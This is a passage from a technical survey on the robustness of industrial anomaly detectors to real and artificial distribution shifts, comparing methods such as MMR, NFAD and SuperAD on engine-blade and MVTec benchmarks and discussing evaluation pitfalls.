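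OWAD offers some protection because an analyst checks each new sample before the detector trains on it. Its reference samples also change only after an update, so small changes can add up until the test detects them. But an analyst who sees only the latest step may approve a long series of small changes. Keeping a copy of the original detector and also comparing new data with its scores would reveal the total change.

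In a factory, a reference part can help distinguish changes in the lamp from changes in the product. If staff photograph the same good bracket every morning and store it safely, any change in its features must come from the lamp or camera. The detector can correct for that change without learning from the day's production. In the drill example, the reference bracket would stay at 0 while the new brackets drifted to 26. Network operators have no equivalent, because replaying old connections can't show whether users' new behaviour is legitimate.

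## Do gains on artificial shifts carry over to real ones?

Gains on artificial shifts don't reliably carry over to real ones. FiCo averages about two points more than RD4AD, the detector it extends, on artificially altered MVTec AD images, but scores five points less on real photographs of engine blades taken under changed conditions. GNL's average lead over RD4AD also shrank, from 3.5 points in the 2023 benchmark to 0.6 points across Mirzaei and colleagues' twelve shifted test sets, many of which contain medical images or street scenes. However, the evidence on real shifts is limited, and much of it measures something other than robustness.

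### Nine detectors on engine blades

The blade photographs come from AeBAD-S, where the background, lighting or camera position changed between training and testing. *NFAD* compares nine detectors on them. The AeBAD-S columns average four test conditions, one of which has no shift, and all values are percentages.

| Detector | MVTec AD, AUROC | AeBAD-S, AUROC | AeBAD-S, AU-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
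| NFAD | 99.0 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| MMR | 98.4 | 84.6 | 88.5 |
| RD4AD | 98.6 | 81.1 | 84.8 |
| Dinomaly | 99.7 | 80.3 | 86.3 |
| MambaAD | 98.7 | 77.9 | 89.0 |
| FiCo | 97.7 | 75.7 | 84.0 |
| RAD | 99.6 | 74.8 | 90.4 |
| PatchCore | 99.1 | 68.5 | 85.8 |
| DeSTSeg | 97.7 | 57.3 | 59.3 |

Dinomaly and RAD are recent detectors with the best scores on MVTec AD. RAD needs no training and compares test images with stored DINOv3 features. NFAD's developers compiled the table, which includes neither GNL nor any of the adaptation methods.

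FiCo's low score may have little to do with the shift. In the same paper, FiCo also scores below RD4AD on unaltered VisA images (88.9% against 96.3%), and its 97.7% on MVTec AD is one point below the figure Chen and colleagues published. Either FiCo suits some products poorly or this was a weak run. Separate FiCo scores for the four AeBAD-S conditions would help settle this, but *NFAD* reports only the average.

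### How much of the loss comes from the shift?

*Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*, which introduced the blade dataset, does give separate AUROCs, averaged over five runs. The last row adds NFAD's own figures.

| Detector | Unshifted | Background | Lighting | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | 66.5 | 48.8 | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| DRAEM | 64.0 | 62.1 | 61.6 | 62.3 |
| PatchCore | 75.2 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 60.1 |
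| RD4AD | 82.4 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 71.9 |
| MMR | 85.6 | 84.4 | 88.8 | 79.9 |
| NFAD | 90.6 | 95.6 | 91.7 | 86.0 |

PatchCore scores 24 points lower on the unshifted blades in AeBAD-S than on MVTec AD. The blades vary in position and scale, whereas most MVTec AD products sit in roughly the same place in every picture. Changing the background or the lighting lowers PatchCore's score by only about a point, and RD4AD scores slightly higher under both changes than without them. Changing the viewpoint has a much larger effect, lowering PatchCore's score by 15 points and RD4AD's by 10.5. A detector's average on AeBAD-S therefore mostly reflects how well it handles unaligned blades and the change in viewpoint.

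None of the corruptions in the standard artificial benchmark simulates a change in camera position. The same problem appeared earlier in research on image classifiers. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) argues that robustness to artificial corruptions does not always predict robustness to real shifts, and that how well it does depends partly on how many categories of corruption a benchmark covers and how evenly it represents them.

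NSA and DRAEM both train on artificial defects. NSA makes them by blending a piece of one image into another. Because the blades move around in the frame, many of these defects land on the background. They are easy to spot there, and the detector learns little about blades from them. Mirzaei and colleagues' method places its distortions on the object, which might avoid this problem, but it would need to be tested on these images.

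Small differences in either table mean little. The lighting condition has 75 normal images, which gives a standard error of about two points for an AUROC near 85%. The spread between training runs is usually under one point but doesn't include this uncertainty because every run uses the same test images. Even with all 1,639 test images pooled, *ShiftSplit-AD* gives a 95% interval of 70.3% to 75.6% for its own detector. The order of RD4AD and Dinomaly, or of FiCo and RAD, could easily change with another set of blades.

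### Hiding patches during training

MMR, or masked multi-scale reconstruction, comes from the same paper as the blades. It has a frozen teacher and a trained student, as RD4AD does, but the student sees only part of each training image:

1. Divide the image into 196 square patches and hide 40% of them at random.
2. Pass only the visible patches through a vision transformer, so that nothing about the hidden ones can leak in.
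3. Put placeholder vectors where the hidden patches were, and let a small decoder produce features for the whole image at three scales.
4. Compare these with the features that a frozen WideResNet-50 extracts from the complete image, and adjust the student to reduce the cosine distance.

At test time the student sees the whole image, and the largest value on the anomaly map becomes the score.

The argument for masking is that the relation between the parts of an object changes less than their appearance. Suppose a blade's tip is always 2 units darker than its root, and the roots in the training images range in brightness from 4 to 6. Under a brighter lamp, a root measures 8 and the tip 6. A memory bank contains only tips between 2 and 4, so this tip is at least 2 units from every stored tip. A student that predicts the tip from the root predicts 6, so its error is zero.

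But the student learns this relation only if the root's brightness varies across the training images. In a factory with one lamp, every root might measure 5, and then "the tip is 3" would fit the training images as well as "the tip is 2 darker than the root".

The results only partly support the argument. MMR's lead over RD4AD is 3.2 points on unshifted blades, 0.1 with a new background, 3.3 under new lighting and 8.0 from a new viewpoint. If hiding patches mainly reduced reliance on style, the lead should grow when the background or lighting changes, but it doesn't. The larger lead from a new viewpoint fits better with the idea that the student learns how the parts of a blade are arranged. MMR also leads on videos of rotating blades filmed from new positions, with an average AUROC of 78.2% against RD4AD's 71.0%.

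Hiding a moderate share of the patches works better than hiding very few or nearly all of them, but the paper reports that comparison only as an average over the four conditions. The student's starting weights, which come from a network that learned to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet pictures, matter at least as much. Without this pretraining, MMR's AUROC falls from 84.7% to 75.1%, six points below RD4AD.

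### Does a newer backbone help?

NFAD's base detector closely resembles MMR but uses DINOv3 as its teacher instead of WideResNet-50. It scores 86.7% even without the filter for nuisance directions, so it accounts for more than half of NFAD's ten-point lead over RD4AD.

That might suggest that a newer pretrained network is most of the answer, but RAD also uses DINOv3 and scores only 74.8%. *NFAD* also reports the unfiltered detector with other teachers:

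| Teacher | AUROC on AeBAD-S, no filter |
|---|---|
| AugReg | 55.2 |
| DINOv2 | 63.0 |
| CLIP | 72.5 |
| DINO | 80.0 |
| DINOv2-R | 85.1 |
| DINOv3 | 86.7 |

The original DINO beats its successor DINOv2 by 17 points, but DINOv2-R, a variant of DINOv2, beats DINOv2 by even more. The choice of network clearly matters, but newer networks aren't reliably better. *NFAD* used the same configuration for all of them, so some might do better with other settings.

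### Other tests of the same detectors

In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) independently tested PatchCore, RD4AD and MMR on AeBAD and on a group of other inspection datasets with artificial changes such as noise, blur, colour jitter and altered perspective. The table shows their image AUROC results in per cent.

| Detector | Other datasets | With artificial changes | AeBAD | AeBAD with drift |
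|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| MMR | 91.2 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
| RD4AD | 90.7 | 48.6 | 80.7 | 77.0 |

MMR, RD4AD and PatchCore rank in the same order on AeBAD as in the two papers above, so that ranking seems reliable. Under artificial changes, RD4AD drops to chance and PatchCore moves from last place to first, so choosing among the three by the artificial test would favor PatchCore, which does worst on AeBAD.

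The last two columns probably separate unshifted from shifted blades. If so, PatchCore loses the fewest points in both tests, and it comes last on AeBAD because it starts so low. In *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*, however, PatchCore loses an average of 5.6 points over the three shifts, compared with 1.8 for RD4AD and 1.2 for MMR. The same detector is best on the blades in both papers, but the most robust one differs.

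Method rankings also differ between real datasets. *RAD* (2024), the dataset paper rather than the detector of the same name, tested 11 methods on finding foreign objects on work platforms under changes of viewpoint, uneven lighting and blur. Memory-bank methods and methods trained with artificial anomalies were among the more robust. On AeBAD-S, however, methods from these two groups (PatchCore, DRAEM and NSA) do worse than RD4AD and MMR. A foreign object on a platform and a tiny groove on the edge of a blade are very different targets, so a good result on one real dataset doesn't replace a test on the product at hand.

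### SuperAD under mixed lighting

The VAND 3.0 workshop at CVPR 2025, a large computer vision conference, included a challenge on MVTec AD 2, whose hidden test sets contain real changes in lighting. One entry, SuperAD by Zhang and colleagues, requires no training and has no component aimed at shifts. For each product, it picks 16 normal images that differ as much as possible from one another, using PatchCore's selection rule but applying it to whole images. It then compares each part of a test image with these references at four depths of a large DINOv2 network and averages the four resulting anomaly maps.

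The challenge server gave SuperAD these scores, in per cent:

| Measure | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for marking defective pixels | 47.2 | 42.5 |
| AU-PRO, limit of 5% | 60.5 | 58.4 |
| F1 for classifying whole images | 70.2 | 74.4 |

SuperAD's F1 for marking defects falls by a tenth from regular to mixed lighting, whereas MSFlow, the best of the seven older detectors under regular lighting, loses more than half. Nearly all of SuperAD's loss comes from three products: cans (17.3% to 1.9%), fabric (77.4% to 65.3%) and wall plugs (13.7% to 6.7%). The other five, which include rice packs, average 54.7% under regular lighting and 54.3% under mixed lighting, so how much the change matters to a factory depends on what it makes.

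SuperAD's lead over PatchCore depends heavily on the measure. Under regular lighting, its F1 is more than 43 points higher. Its AU-PRO, which needs no threshold, is only 6.7 points above the 53.8% that Zhang and colleagues report for PatchCore, though the lead would be about 19 points over the lower PatchCore figure quoted in *Reproducing INP-Former*. Zhang and colleagues chose SuperAD's threshold using the labelled public test images, which include real defects and altered lighting, and a factory with only normal images couldn't do this. SuperAD also uses a much larger network than PatchCore normally does, so the remaining lead doesn't show that SuperAD selects reference images better.

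### Shifting only the normal images

*ShiftSplit-AD* tests two artificial shifts on photographs of bottles, one that adds noise to only the normal images and one that adds it to both classes. Its filter raises AUROC from 74.2% to 98.7% when only the normal images are noisy, but the gain is smaller, from 72.6% to 92.0%, when the defective ones are noisy too.

If only the normal images have added noise, the noise perfectly predicts the label. A detector could reach 100% by giving every noisy image a low score, without examining the bottles. This test can't measure whether noise also hides defects unless the defective images have the same noise.

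AUROC can also make a useless detector look tolerable. The unfiltered detector scored 74.2%, but it rejected every noisy bottle at a fixed threshold.

### Pooling conditions and counting losses

In Efe and Temizel's tests, SALAD is the best of the four detectors that compare images with normal data when AUROC is calculated separately for each altered condition, but the worst when it is calculated over all the images together. The separate figures are the better guide if a factory can set a threshold for each condition; otherwise, the pooled figure is.

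Results on AeBAD-S also mix the two ways of computing AUROC. *NFAD* averages four separate AUROCs, while *ShiftSplit-AD* computes a single AUROC over all the images, so its 72.9% doesn't belong in the comparison of nine detectors above.

Counting losses in points also favours weak detectors, which have little to lose. Efe and Temizel therefore divide the loss by the detector's original margin over chance:

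$$\text{relative drop}=100\times\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{mixed}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-50},$$

where $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the AUROC on unaltered images and $A_{\text{mixed}}$ the AUROC on the pooled altered and unaltered ones, both in per cent. AnomalyCLIP, which uses no images of the product, falls from 57.3% to 54.3%. PatchCore falls from 75.4% to 65.7%. In points, AnomalyCLIP looks three times as robust. In relative terms it loses 41% of its margin and PatchCore 38%. Pemula and colleagues also use a relative measure, the Average Relative Drop, for RobustAD, their dataset of controlled real shifts.

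### Training on changes that resemble the test

Pemula and colleagues built RobustAD because artificial transformations often fail to capture real variation. According to Efe and Temizel, Pemula and colleagues also warn that training with a benchmark's own perturbations can leak the test conditions to the model. The obvious example is GNL's AutoContrast, which Liao and colleagues object to.

Such an overlap doesn't always explain a method's robustness. When Efe and Temizel added brightness and zoom changes to their classifier's training, its pooled AUROC rose by 1.6 points, but its AUROC on unaltered images rose by about as much, 1.7 points. They could check this only because they trained the classifier with and without the overlapping changes, a comparison missing for GNL's AutoContrast.

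Testing on real photographs reduces the overlap between training alterations and test shifts but doesn't eliminate it. NFAD's altered training images imitate new lighting and new backgrounds, two of the three shifts in AeBAD-S. This imitation probably adds little to the filter's gain here, since most of the gain remains when NFAD builds the filter without altered images.

### Test sets full of defects

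Some measures make detectors look far better on AeBAD-S than they would in use, because 1,149 of its 1,639 images are defective. *NFAD* reports F1 for classifying whole images, using the threshold that gives the highest score. A detector that flagged every image would average 83.0% on this measure over the four conditions. PatchCore's 84.3% is only 1.3 points above that baseline, while NFAD's 91.3% is a real improvement.

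The same applies to precision, the share of flagged items that are defective. Suppose a detector catches 80% of defective blades and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. We can compare its precision on the AeBAD-S test set with its precision on 10,000 blades of which 1% are defective.

| | AeBAD-S | 10,000 blades, 1% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Defective blades flagged | 919 | 80 |
| Sound blades flagged | 98 | 1,980 |
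| Precision | 90% | 4% |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in both columns. On the test set, nine in ten flags are correct, but in the second column an inspector would check about 25 sound blades for every defective one. If a shift doubled the false-alarm rate to 40%, precision on AeBAD-S would fall only to 82%, but the number of sound blades the inspector has to check would rise from 1,980 to 3,960.
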